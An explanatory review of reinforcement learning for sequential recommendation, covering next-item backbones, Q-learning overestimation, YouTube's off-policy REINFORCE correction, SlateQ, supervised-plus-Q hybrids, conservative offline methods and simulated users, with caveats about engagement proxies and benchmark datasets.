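# Reinforcement learning for sequential recommendation and the risks of optimising engagement

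## What is a sequential recommender, and why train one by reinforcement learning?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Shops, video platforms, music services and social networks all depend on such systems. The older kind works from a person's general tastes. A sequential recommender chooses the next item using the ordered record of what the person did before. Tang and Wang (2018), in *Personalized Top-N Sequential Recommendation via Convolutional Sequence Embedding*, explain why order matters with the example of a customer who has just bought an iPhone and will probably want accessories for it soon, although the same customer hardly ever buys phone accessories. A system that used only general tastes would not recommend the accessories.

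Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose the actions that bring in the most reward over a series of steps. In recommendation, the actions are items to recommend. The reward is a number that the operator usually computes from engagement signals, which are recorded behaviour, such as a click, a like, minutes watched or a return visit, that the operator takes as a sign of interest. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) found only a few papers on the subject from 2005 to 2017 and a clear rise from 2018, after researchers had brought in deep neural networks. Reinforcement learning is attractive because it can train a system to look further ahead than the next click, but the worry is that the system will pursue clicks and minutes watched, which only stand in for what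 people value.

### From a history to a ranking

Suppose a visitor to an online camping shop clicks on a small tent, a large tent, a sleeping mat and a gas stove, and then buys the stove. The four clicks and the purchase form a session of five events. After the second event, the recommender takes the list "small tent, large tent" as input and outputs a score for every item in the catalogue, often tens of thousands. The shop ranks the items by score and displays the top few. It also logs each event, recording the visitor, the time, the item and whether the event was a click or a purchase.

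Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, separate explicit feedback, such as a star rating, from implicit feedback, such as a click, a purchase or a comment. This visitor left only implicit feedback, which is plentiful but records what people chose and not what they rejected. The visitor did not click on any rucksack, and the log does not record why. They may dislike the shop's rucksacks, own one already, or never have scrolled down to them. Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2015), in *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that the natural reading of a missing event is that the user did not know the item existed, but that dislike becomes a likelier explanation the more popular the item is. They therefore drew their examples of wrong choices in proportion to popularity. Treating randomly drawn, untouched items as wrong answers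 is called negative sampling, and it relies on a guess about why the click is missing.

To turn a history into scores, a model first compresses the history into a vector, a list of perhaps 64 numbers. The network that does this is called the backbone, and many papers use the same three. GRU4Rec (Hidasi and colleagues) is a recurrent network that processes events one at a time and updates a running summary after each. Caser (Tang and Wang) stacks the vectors of the last few items into a grid and slides small filters over it, as if it were an image, to detect combinations (milk and butter together predict flour better than either alone). SASRec (Kang and McAuley) uses self-attention, the mechanism inside Transformer language models, to compute a weight for each earlier item, so an old event can count as much as the latest one. *Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the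 LLM Paradigm* (Huang, 2025) calls SASRec the field's default starting point.

The ordinary way to train a backbone is to have it predict the next item in recorded sessions. The camping session supplies four exercises: predict the second event from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. Xin, Arapakis and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, set out the standard recipe. The model turns its scores y₁ … yₙ for the n items into probabilities:

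pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + … + exp(yₙ))

The training loss, called cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the item the user took next. If the model gave the sleeping mat a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3. At 50%, it is 0.69. Since the probabilities must add up to one, raising the mat's probability lowers the total for the rest of the catalogue, so every other item serves as a mild negative example.

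### Recommendation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning requires restating the same task as a Markov decision process. In *Model-enhanced Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) define the five elements of this process for shopping sessions in the usual way, and their settings fit the camping example.

| Element | Meaning | In the camping session, after two events |
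|---|---|---|
| State, s | What the user has done so far | Small tent, large tent |
| Action, a | The recommended item | Sleeping mat |
| Transition, P(s′ given s, a) | The probability of each possible next state | The history becomes small tent, large tent, mat |
| Reward, r | The number that follows the recommendation | 0.2 for a click, 1 for a purchase |
| Discount factor, γ | How much later rewards count, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

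"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The assumption is mild when the state contains the history, although in practice Li and colleagues, like Xin and colleagues, keep only the last ten items. A policy, written π, gives each item a probability of being recommended in a given state.

The definition of an action depends on what the log records. A platform that logs its own recommendations can record what it offered and how the user responded. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for feeds and streaming services, uses both. Its state holds the most recent recommendations and the user's feedback on each, and an episode ends when the user leaves. The public shopping logs list only what visitors did, so Xin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both treat the item the visitor went to next as the action. The sleeping mat therefore counts as a recommendation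 even if the visitor found it through the search box. The next state is also always the old history plus the "recommended" item, so these logs contain no case of a recommendation that a user turned down.

The quantity to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of the rewards with later ones shrunk:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

After the two tents, the rest of the camping session consists of two clicks and then a purchase. With γ = 0.5, the return is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55. With γ = 0, only the immediate click counts, so the return is 0.2, the same as for a visitor who clicks once and leaves. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.81 = 1.19, and the purchase two steps later accounts for about two thirds of it.

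No one knows in advance how a session will go, so the algorithms work with expected returns, in two versions:

Vπ(s) = the expected return from state s when policy π makes every choice

Qπ(s, a) = the expected return from state s when the first recommendation is a and π makes every choice after that

Q is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the V of the next state. Suppose, for simplicity, that every visitor who has looked at two tents would click on a sleeping mat, then click on the stove and buy it. The state after the mat is worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, so recommending the mat has a Q of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. Suppose also that a third tent would always get a click, but that visitors who go on comparing tents click once more and leave. Recommending the tent has a Q of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Both items earn the same immediate reward, so the mat has a higher Q only because of the rewards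 that follow.

The literature calls this optimising "long-term engagement", but the horizon is shorter than the phrase suggests. Xin and colleagues chose γ = 0.5, rather than the 0.95 or 0.99 common in game playing, because the sequences in their data average only six events. At 0.5, a purchase ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value. *RecoMind* also counts rewards only up to the end of the session. The sum of rewards does not include whether the user comes back next month or is glad to have come at all.

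### The case for it, and the trouble with live trials

Li and colleagues describe next-item training as greedy because it aims at immediate engagement and ignores what follows. This criticism matters only if recommendations change what users do later. Xin and colleagues argue that they do, so the full decision process is a better model than the one behind bandit algorithms, which are simpler methods that also learn from rewards but assume that an action doesn't change the user's state. Huang adds that the "next item" in the log had usually been shown to the user by an earlier recommender. If so, a model trained to reproduce the log is partly learning the old system's choices, and it reflects the user's own interests only indirectly.

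The other attraction of reinforcement learning is that the operator can choose what to reward. Cross-entropy gives a click and a purchase the same weight, and fewer than one in twenty events in the standard data are purchases. Xin and colleagues set the purchase reward at five times the click reward. An operator could also reward novelty or time watched. This is a weaker argument for reinforcement learning in particular, because anyone can weight purchases more heavily in the cross-entropy loss. Even then, that loss has no term for the consequences of a recommendation.

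A shop's recommender has less room to learn by trial and error than a program learning to play a game. An untrained policy facing 70,000 items recommends more or less at random, and Xin and colleagues warn that users may quickly abandon a service whose suggestions do not match their interests. Li and colleagues add that live interaction is too expensive. Some groups train against a simulated user instead, as in *RecoMind*. Most of the work covered here uses offline reinforcement learning, which *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Long-Term User Behavior Prediction* (2025) defines as learning from a fixed dataset of states, recommended items, feedback and next states, with no further interaction. However, such a dataset contains no evidence about recommendations that were never made.

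### Scores and datasets

Researchers mostly judge these models by next-item prediction on sessions held out from training. Suppose that after the two tents a model ranks a lantern first, a third tent second, the sleeping mat third, a rucksack fourth and the stove fifth, and the visitor's next item is the mat. The hit ratio at k, or HR@k, is the share of test events in which the true next item is among the top k, so this event is a hit for HR@5 and a miss for HR@2. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes position into account. With one correct item at rank r, it equals 1/log₂(r + 1) if r is no greater than k, and zero otherwise. The mat scores 0.5 at rank three, but would have scored 1 at rank one and 0.39 at rank five. Researchers then average the scores over all test events. One of several reasons to doubt this kind of test is that the lantern counts as an error even if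 the visitor would have liked it.

A hit ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many items were ranked. Kang and McAuley ranked the true item against 100 randomly drawn others, so a random ranking would put it in the top ten about 10% of the time. Xin and colleagues ranked the whole catalogue, so a random ranking would almost never do so. On this test, an ordinary SASRec had the right item in its top ten for 59% of purchases and 31% of clicks on RetailRocket. That dataset is one of the two that Xin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use. Purchases are presumably easier to predict because people tend to look at an item shortly before they buy it.

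RetailRocket comes from a real e-commerce site and covers four and a half months. After both teams dropped very short sequences and rare items, it holds 195,523 sequences over 70,852 items, with 1,176,680 clicks and 57,269 "purchases". The teams count a page view as a click and an addition to the shopping cart as a purchase. The raw data contain 69,332 additions to a cart but only 22,457 completed transactions, so most of the "purchases" in the results tables may be items that the shopper never bought.

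The Yoochoose dataset, which some papers call RC15 or RSC15, was first used in a contest. ACM RecSys' *RecSys Challenge 2015* (2015) describes six months of click sessions, some with purchases, from a big European retailer of garden tools, toys, clothes and electronics. Contestants had to predict whether a session would end in a purchase and, if so, which items the user would buy. Hidasi and colleagues trained GRU4Rec on nearly 8 million sessions from the dataset. The reinforcement-learning papers use a sample of 200,000 sessions, with 26,702 items, 1,110,965 clicks and 43,946 purchases.

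The order of a user's history matters much more for predictions on Yoochoose than on RetailRocket. In *Does It Look Sequential?*, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) trained SASRec on 15 datasets in their true order, then shuffled each test user's history and measured how much the predictions worsened. They kept one event type per dataset, either views or clicks. Shuffling reduced HR@10 by 22% on Yoochoose, from 0.396 to 0.308, and by 90% on one music dataset. On RetailRocket it fell by only 4%, from 0.326 to 0.315, and GRU4Rec lost only 7%. Predicting the next view on RetailRocket therefore depends far more on which items a visitor has looked at than on their order, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about sequences.

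## How is a policy learned from logged behaviour?

The most direct way to learn from a log is Q-learning. It estimates the value of every item in every state, and the system then recommends the item with the highest estimate. For each logged step, the algorithm computes a target,

y = r + γ × (the highest Q of any item in the next state),

and moves Q(s, a) towards it. The target contains another of the network's own estimates, a practice that researchers call bootstrapping. In principle the log can come from any recommender, because the target uses the best next item and not the one that the old recommender happened to show. In practice Q-learning on logs works badly, and most of the methods described here either repair it or avoid it.

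### Why plain Q-learning fails

Using the highest Q of any item leads to overestimation. Suppose that 1,000 items are all truly worth 1, and that the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical estimate is about right, but the system picks the item with the highest one. *Value Penalized Q-Learning for Recommender Systems* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the expected maximum of n noisy estimates, which here comes to about 2.6. The system therefore values the state at about 2.6 instead of 1. The overestimation gets worse as the catalogue grows. With the 70,852 items of RetailRocket, the highest estimate would be about 3.1.

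A program learning to play a game would try the overrated move, receive a reward of 1 and lower its estimate. A program learning from a log can't correct its estimate this way if the old recommender never showed the item in that state.

Bootstrapping then carries the error backwards through the session. With γ = 0.5, an excess of 1.6 in the last state adds 0.8 to the target one step earlier. Taking the maximum there adds another 1.6, so the target before that is 1.2 too high, and the excess at earlier steps continues to 1.4 and upwards, approaching a limit of 1.6. With γ = 0.99 and the same noise at every step, the limit would be about 160. The short horizons common in recommendation therefore limit the overestimation.

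A neural network can make the problem worse because it shares parameters across items. Raising the estimated value of one item also raises the estimates for similar items, including those used to compute the next target. Textbooks call the combination of a network that generalises, bootstrapping, and data from a different policy the "deadly triad". Learning can remain stable with any two of these, but the estimates may grow without limit when all three are present.

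Double Q-learning partly corrects this overestimation by training two copies of the network and using one to estimate the value of the item that the other picks. If their errors were independent, the second copy's estimate for the chosen item would average 1, not 2.6. But both copies are trained on the same log, so they may well have the same errors for items missing from it.

Shopping logs add a further problem because they contain no rejected items. Xin and colleagues pointed out that nothing in Q-learning then keeps the values of items people did not choose low. Adding randomly drawn items with a reward of zero doesn't solve this. Xin and Arapakis (2021) tried it in *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems*, using a GRU4Rec backbone on RetailRocket. With these items added, Q-learning alone had the next purchase in its top five 30% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary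 next-item training.

### Correcting for the old recommender

YouTube took a different route. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, chose a method that adjusts the policy directly, partly because value-based methods tend to be unstable with neural networks. For each logged recommendation, REINFORCE changes the network's parameters in the direction

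R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed and ∇ log π is the change that makes the item more probable. There is no maximum and no bootstrapping, so the overestimation described above doesn't arise.

REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained made the recommendations. In logged data, a different policy, the logging policy β, made them, so items that β showed more often get more updates. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with ten items with rewards from 1 to 10. The logging policy showed the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best item once in 55. Uncorrected REINFORCE ends up recommending each item with probability proportional to its reward times its logging probability. The two middle items get about 14% each, and the best item gets 4.5%, the same as the worst.

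The remedy is to multiply each update by an importance weight, π(a | s) / β(a | s). If the old system showed a video 1% of the time in some state and the new policy would show it 5% of the time, each logged showing counts five times. With this weight, the simulated policy finds the best item.

An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for all later steps, because the new policy would have continued the session differently. These products can grow quickly, since ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current step, which introduces some bias, and capped it at e³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They think the policy probably overfitted to a few logged videos that had earned high rewards by chance.

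YouTube also had no record of β. Several recommenders had produced the log, the team didn't control all of them, and some always made the same choice in the same state. The team therefore trained a second output layer to predict which video this mixture of recommenders would show, and used its probabilities as the denominator.

So the method needs a good estimate of β. If β is estimated at 0.1% when it is really 1%, the item is weighted ten times too heavily, up to the cap. The method also needs a logging policy that gave every worthwhile item some chance of being shown, because weighting cannot correct for an item that never appears in the log. To widen the coverage, YouTube filled some places in its lists by sampling from the policy instead of always taking the most probable videos. When it gave such lists to 5% of users in a test and trained on the results, viewing time rose by 0.07%.

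### From one item to a page

The correction so far produces a policy that is good at choosing one item, whereas YouTube shows many. Chen and colleagues treated a page as K independent draws from π with the duplicates removed. An item then appears with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Putting this probability into the REINFORCE update in place of π multiplies each update by

K(1 − π)^(K−1).

With K = 16 and π = 0.01, the multiplier is 16 × 0.99¹⁵, or 13.8. With π = 0.5, it is 16 × 0.5¹⁵, or 0.0005. A good video with a small probability therefore gets a much larger push than it would without the multiplier. A video at 0.5 is almost certain to appear in sixteen draws, so it gets practically no push, and other good videos can take up the remaining probability. Chen and colleagues checked this in a second simulation, with one item worth 10, one worth 9 and eight worth 1. The standard correction put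 nearly all the probability on the best item. With the multiplier for two draws, the top two items split roughly 60 to 40, according to the reading of the published chart in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one item on the page and that the return from an item doesn't depend on its neighbours.

The team then ran A/B tests on YouTube, where the model was one of many that nominated videos for a separate ranking system. The reward counted user activity over the following 4 to 10 hours. With the standard correction, the share of nominations from outside the videos the old model nominated most nearly tripled. Viewing time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos. Adding the top-K multiplier with K = 16 then raised viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos fell by 0.16%. The two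 gains can't be added together, because each version supplied the training data for the next.

Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% increase as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. The same reasoning would imply that users enjoyed themselves slightly less after the top-K change, which YouTube adopted. It is safer to read both results as small changes in how much people watched.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method and restores some of the discarded ratios. The researchers trained on five billion interactions with a music service, where a like earned a reward of 1 and a complete listen 0.1. The estimated reward per session was 0.631 with up to ten ratios in the weight, 0.625 with one ratio and 0.613 with no correction. Ordinary next-item training on only the tracks that people liked or played in full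 reached 0.618, so REINFORCE without the correction did worse than a much simpler method.

Their best cap was 0.5. The new policy starts as a copy of the estimated logging policy, so every ratio starts at 1 and every weight starts at the cap. A weight falls below the cap only when the new policy becomes less than half as likely as the old one to make the logged choices. The correction therefore reduces the weight of choices that the new policy has become much less likely to make, but it can't give extra weight to tracks that the old system rarely chose, which was its original purpose. Matveev and colleagues also did not run a live test. Their reward estimates depend on a learned model of listeners and on the same estimated logging policy that they used in training, so an error in that policy could distort both the training and the score.

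### SlateQ: putting a value on a whole list

A catalogue of 1,000 items yields about 8 trillion different sets of five. No log covers more than a sliver of them, so a system can't learn the value of each list separately. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, made the problem manageable with two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from the list, and both the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked. The value of a list A is then an average over the possible picks:

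Q(s, A) = sum over the items i in A of P(i | s, A) × Q(s, i)

Here P is the chance that the user picks item i from this list, and Q(s, i) is the value that follows if they do. Many recommenders already estimate P when they predict clicks.

For the camping shop's visitor, a click on a third tent was worth 0.3 and a click on the sleeping mat 0.55. Suppose the tent is three times as attractive as the mat, the mat is as attractive as ignoring the list, and ignoring the list is worth nothing. When shown the tent and the mat, the visitor picks the tent 60% of the time and the mat 20% of the time, so the list is worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.29. If the tent is replaced with a lantern that is as attractive as the mat and worth 0.5, the visitor picks each item a third of the time and the list is worth 0.35. The second list gets fewer clicks (67% against 80%) but is worth more because its average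 click is worth more.

SlateQ can estimate the next state's value by searching for the best possible list, as in Q-learning, or by using the list the system actually showed next, a variant called SARSA. SARSA takes no maximum during training, so it doesn't feed overestimates back into its targets. It learns the value of an item *if the old recommender continues to serve the user afterwards*. The operator improves the policy by ranking items on those values, collecting a new log and training again. This requires no estimate of β, but it requires recent data from the system the operator wants to improve, with enough variety in the lists. Values learned from another system's old log would assume that system was still choosing what users see.

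In a simulation with 20 items and lists of three, SlateQ with SARSA earned 6.3% more than random lists. Q-learning that treated each of the 1,140 possible lists as a separate action earned 2.2% more and took about six times as long to train. Ie and colleagues also tested SlateQ with a wrong model of user choice. SlateQ assumed that users compared all the items at once, but the simulated users scanned the list from top to bottom. It still earned 4.1–4.8% more than random lists, compared with 2.3% for a recommender that optimised only immediate engagement. In a three-week live test on YouTube, the SARSA version produced sessions with significantly more engagement time than the production system, though they gave the size of the gain only in a chart.

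The assumption of a single pick suits a video service, where people watch one thing at a time, better than a shop, where a visitor may add a stove and a gas canister to the basket from the same page. Ie and colleagues also acknowledge that a thumbnail can arouse curiosity without a click, which the second assumption rules out.

### Two heads on one backbone

Since public shopping logs leave out the shop's own recommendations, there is no clear β to estimate. The approach that Xin and colleagues introduced in 2020 sidesteps the question. They attach two output layers, or heads, to one backbone. The supervised head predicts the next item with the usual cross-entropy loss, L_s. The Q head estimates values with the Q-learning loss

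L_q = (r + γ × highest Q in the next state − Q(s, a))².

Self-Supervised Q-learning (SQN) trains a supervised head and a Q-learning head on the sum of their losses, L_s + L_q. The supervised head makes all the recommendations and supplies the negative examples that Q-learning lacks. The Q head is used only for its auxiliary loss, which helps train the backbone.

Self-Supervised Actor-Critic (SAC, not to be confused with the better-known Soft Actor-Critic) also uses the Q head to weight the training examples. After a warm-up with SQN, it multiplies L_s by Q(s, a), so that steps which led to purchases count for more. The system holds Q fixed in this product, so that it can't reduce the loss by simply lowering its values. (The pseudocode that Xin and colleagues printed leaves L_q out after the warm-up, which would stop the Q head from learning, but their text describes training both heads together.)

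Xin and Arapakis saw two weaknesses in this. The Q head still had no examples of bad choices, and Q depends on how much of the session is left: a poor click early in a long session can have a high Q because of everything that came after it. Their Supervised Negative Q-learning (SNQN) draws ten untouched items at each step and adds a loss for each:

(r⁻ + γ × highest Q in the *same* state − Q(s, a⁻))², with r⁻ = 0.

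The state stays the same on the assumption that ignoring an item does not change the user. An ignored item is therefore worth γ times as much as the best available item, the equivalent of losing one step. Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic (SA2C) replaces SAC's weight with an advantage, which is the logged item's Q minus the average Q of that item and the ten sampled ones. If the logged item has a Q of 0.55 and the others all have 0.2, the average is 0.23 and the weight is 0.32. A long remaining session raises all eleven values, so subtracting the average removes much of its effect.

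| Method | Loss (L_n is the loss on sampled items) | NDCG@10 for purchases, RetailRocket, SASRec backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Next-item training only | L_s | 0.451 |
| SQN | L_s + L_q | 0.481 |
| SAC | Q × L_s + L_q | 0.484 |
| SNQN | L_s + L_q + L_n | 0.502 |
| SA2C | advantage × L_s + L_q + L_n | 0.525 |

The supervised head produced all of these scores. SNQN's Q head can also rank items, but much less accurately. With GRU4Rec on RetailRocket, it placed the next purchase in its top five 31% of the time, compared with 52% for the same model's supervised head.

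Xin and colleagues argued that recommending from the supervised head makes off-policy correction unnecessary. This avoids the calculation, but the recommendations still depend on the logging policy. A supervised head imitates the log, so in the ten-item simulation, SQN's head would give the best item its logged share of 1 in 55. SAC's weighted loss leads to probabilities proportional to β × Q, as uncorrected REINFORCE does, and gives the best item 4.5%. If the old recommender rarely showed good items, these methods will tend to show them rarely too.

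Xin and Arapakis tried adding an importance weight to SA2C, using an item's popularity in place of β. On Yoochoose, NDCG@10 for purchases fell from 0.365 to 0.355. This is weak evidence against the correction, because the test measures agreement with the log. On a score that counted rare items more heavily, the correction helped slightly with clicks but not with purchases. Popularity is also a crude substitute for β, since it ignores the user's state.

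### Conservative methods

Another family of methods keeps Q-learning but stops it from relying on values that the log can't support. Implicit Q-learning, from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never looks up the value of an unlogged action during training. It trains a separate estimate of the state's value, V(s), on logged actions only. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is

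τ × u² if u is positive, and (1 − τ) × u² if u is negative.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses τ = 0.7 in its sample code, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives the same value as typical. At 0.7, an error of +2 (V too low) adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to the loss, while an error of −2 (V too high) adds only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. V therefore settles above the average of the logged values, at a point statisticians call an expectile. If the log contains two items equally often in some state, one worth 0 and the other 1, V settles at 0.7. With τ = 0.5, V would be the average, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged item.

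Q then learns from the target r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error, which averages over what happened next. Kostrikov and colleagues separated the two steps because an asymmetric loss on the whole target would also favour lucky outcomes, so an item that happened to precede one excellent session would look like an excellent item.

Implicit Q-learning obtains a policy by imitating the log, with each example weighted by exp(η(Q − V)), where η sets how strongly value affects the weight. This resembles SAC's weighting, but in the ten-item simulation with η = 1, the exponential would give the best item 40% of the probability instead of 4.5%. A larger η would give that item more, but would also make the policy rely more on Q.

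The method needs no estimate of β, but the old recommender must have shown something good in each kind of state, because V can't exceed the value of the best logged action. This requirement is hard to meet in recommendation. The same history of ten items seldom occurs twice, so most states have a single logged item and the network has to pool similar histories. If it pools visitors who wanted different things, a high expectile reflects the visitors who were easiest to please rather than the better recommendation. Setting τ too high is risky even without this problem. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high expectile cut the method's total return by 16%.

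Value-penalised Q-learning, by Gao and colleagues, keeps the maximum over all items but lowers the values of uncertain ones. It trains several Q-functions and measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of their predictions, σ. Before taking the maximum, it multiplies each value by 1/(1 + λσ), with λ = 20. The overrated item from the first example, with an estimate of 2.6 and a σ of 0.5, drops to 0.24. A well-sampled item with an estimate of 1 and a σ of 0.01 drops only to 0.83, so it now has the higher value.

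Earlier methods subtracted λσ instead. Gao and colleagues objected that subtraction needs a larger λ for a larger catalogue, which can push values below zero and make training unstable. But multiplication works like a smaller discount factor wherever the Q-functions disagree, so with a large enough λ, the system learns little beyond the immediate reward.

Gao and colleagues used the resulting values to weight a supervised head, as SAC does. With SASRec on RetailRocket, NDCG@20 for purchases was 0.460 for next-item training, 0.563 for SAC and 0.591 with the penalty. Recommending directly from the Q head gave the worst results of the four variants they compared, even with the penalty. The method needs no estimate of β, but it assumes that the Q-functions give different values for items that the logging policy rarely showed. They all learn from the same log, so they could give the same wrong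 value, which the penalty would not change.

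## How are models of user behaviour built, and what are they used for?

Conservative methods keep a policy away from recommendations that the log barely covers. A user model instead fills this gap by predicting how users would respond to recommendations that nobody made, so a policy can train on simulated sessions.

### Response and next state

A user model predicts the user's response to a recommendation, such as a click or the fraction of a video watched, and the next state. Each logged recommendation provides an example for training the model to predict responses. If the response is a number, researchers adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. If it is a click on one of several displayed items, they maximise the probability the model assigns to the recorded clicks, as in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for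 Online Recommendation* (2019).

Once a model can predict the user's response, it usually needs little extra learning to produce the next state. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes the next state from the old state, the recommended item and the response, so only the response is uncertain. For example, if the camping shop's visitor has looked at two tents and the policy recommends a lantern, the model might predict a click probability of 0.3. A simulation can then draw a random number to decide whether to add "lantern, clicked" or "lantern, ignored" to the history, before the policy chooses again. Any error in the predicted response therefore also affects the next state.

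Designers use user models mainly to generate artificial experience for training a policy. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) summarise a standard procedure in *MOPO*, a paper on offline reinforcement learning in general. The algorithm starts from a logged state, lets the policy act for a few steps while the model predicts the outcomes, and adds these steps to the training data. It then updates the policy on the real and artificial steps together. Yu, Thomas and colleagues argue that this is more stable than Q-learning on the log alone, because the model learns from recorded outcomes rather than its own estimates. Designers can also use the model's predictions in an auxiliary loss to help train a backbone network, or to evaluate a finished policy.

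### Adversarial models and Virtual Taobao

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, assumed that users choose from a displayed list A whatever gives them the most reward, with some randomness. The chance of picking item i is then

P(i | s, A) = exp(r(s, i)) / sum over the items j in A of exp(r(s, j)),

where ignoring the list counts as one of the items. Rewards of 1.1 for a tent and 0 for both the sleeping mat and ignoring the list give 60%, 20% and 20%, the same probabilities as in the SlateQ example.

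The log records choices but not rewards, so the researchers modelled both by training two networks against each other. One network generates choices, and the other is trained to assign higher rewards to real choices than to generated ones. The generator is then trained to increase the rewards its choices receive, which makes them more like the real ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues proved that, in the version behind their main results, the contest has the same solution as maximising the probability of the recorded clicks under the formula above. Economists have used similar choice models since the 1970s. A version that does not reduce to this formula did better on Yelp reviews, where its top-ranked item was the user's real choice 76% of the time on average, against 73% for the main version. The main version had mixed results across six datasets. On a news service it ranked the clicked article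 first 42.1% of the time, against 41.9% for an ordinary tree-based classifier. On Yoochoose it reached 52.9%, against 61.3% for the best alternative.

They then trained a policy inside the user model. They could not run a live test, so they tested the policy on a second user model, fitted to 1,000 other people. With five news articles per page, its click rate was 77%, compared with 71% for a policy that picked the articles most likely to get an immediate click. If both user models make the same mistake about how people choose, this test cannot detect it.

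Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, simulated shoppers on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, to improve its search rankings. They first ran a random ranking policy on part of the live site and collected about 400 million records. One network then generated customers and their search requests, and another generated whether each customer bought something, turned the page or left. A third network learned to distinguish simulated interactions from real ones, and the customer model earned reward for simulated interactions that the third network classified as real.

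To check the simulator, the team compared a million generated customers with real ones. The mix of customers and the purchase rates of different groups looked similar in the published charts. In a test on the real site, the policy trained in the simulator led to a purchase on 10.1% of result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies trained directly on the records. This is better evidence than any comparison inside a simulator, but the differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The competing policies were also simple, mainly imitating the random rankings that had preceded a purchase.

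Researchers still use the Virtual Taobao simulator as a test environment, despite its serious limits. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that it contains no actual items. The policy receives 88 numbers that describe a user and returns 27 that describe an item. The same paper reports that a recommendation has no effect on the user's next round. If so, planning ahead cannot improve results there. Yet *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling* used the simulator to study long-term preferences. The click rates of two earlier methods fell as users' histories grew longer. The paper attributes this to the methods, but the way the simulator handles long histories could also be the cause.

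### Environments with adjustable rules

Other simulators, such as RecSim, which Google released in 2019, let the researcher specify what users like, how they choose and how their interests change. The SlateQ experiments used simulated users of this kind. KuaiSim (2023) instead fits its users' responses to logs from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, and offers separate tasks for single requests, whole sessions and return visits. Researchers can use these simulators to test how a policy would do if users got bored faster, but not to find out how fast real users get bored.

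Gao, Zhang and colleagues built two environments from real users' responses. The first uses KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people watched almost all of 3,327 videos, so it records the response to nearly any recommendation. The second uses KuaiRand, for which Kuaishou inserted 1.19 million randomly chosen videos into the feeds of 27,285 users. They added an invented rule that ends a session when the policy repeats a category within a few rounds, and limited sessions to 30 rounds.

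In the KuaiRec environment, four policies trained on a user model earned total rewards of 11 to 20 per session, while four that learned directly from the log earned 2 to 5. This gap may overstate the advantage of training on simulated sessions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues explain that the quitting rule is extremely hard to learn from sparse logs, whereas a user model can generate as many sessions as training requires. In addition, one of the four weaker policies, SQN, made its recommendations from its less accurate Q head.

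### Language models as simulated users

Recent simulators use a large language model to play the user. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed papers on recommenders that involve language-model agents. Papers on simulators made up 13.3% of the total in 2024 (about four papers) and 24.7% in 2025 (about 23).

Agent4Rec, an early example, prompts a language model to write a user profile and then act as that user. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic-Guided Dynamic Profile Optimization for LLM-based User Simulators in Sequential Recommendation*, object that the profile never changes, so any mistake in it persists through the session, and that the session is only a single set of recommendations split into pages. Their method compares the simulated user's decisions with the real user's and revises the profile where they differ. A model they trained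 for this task correctly identified what was wrong with a profile 92% of the time, compared with 63% for a general-purpose model. These figures don't measure how closely the simulator matches the user's behaviour, which could still differ even with a better profile.

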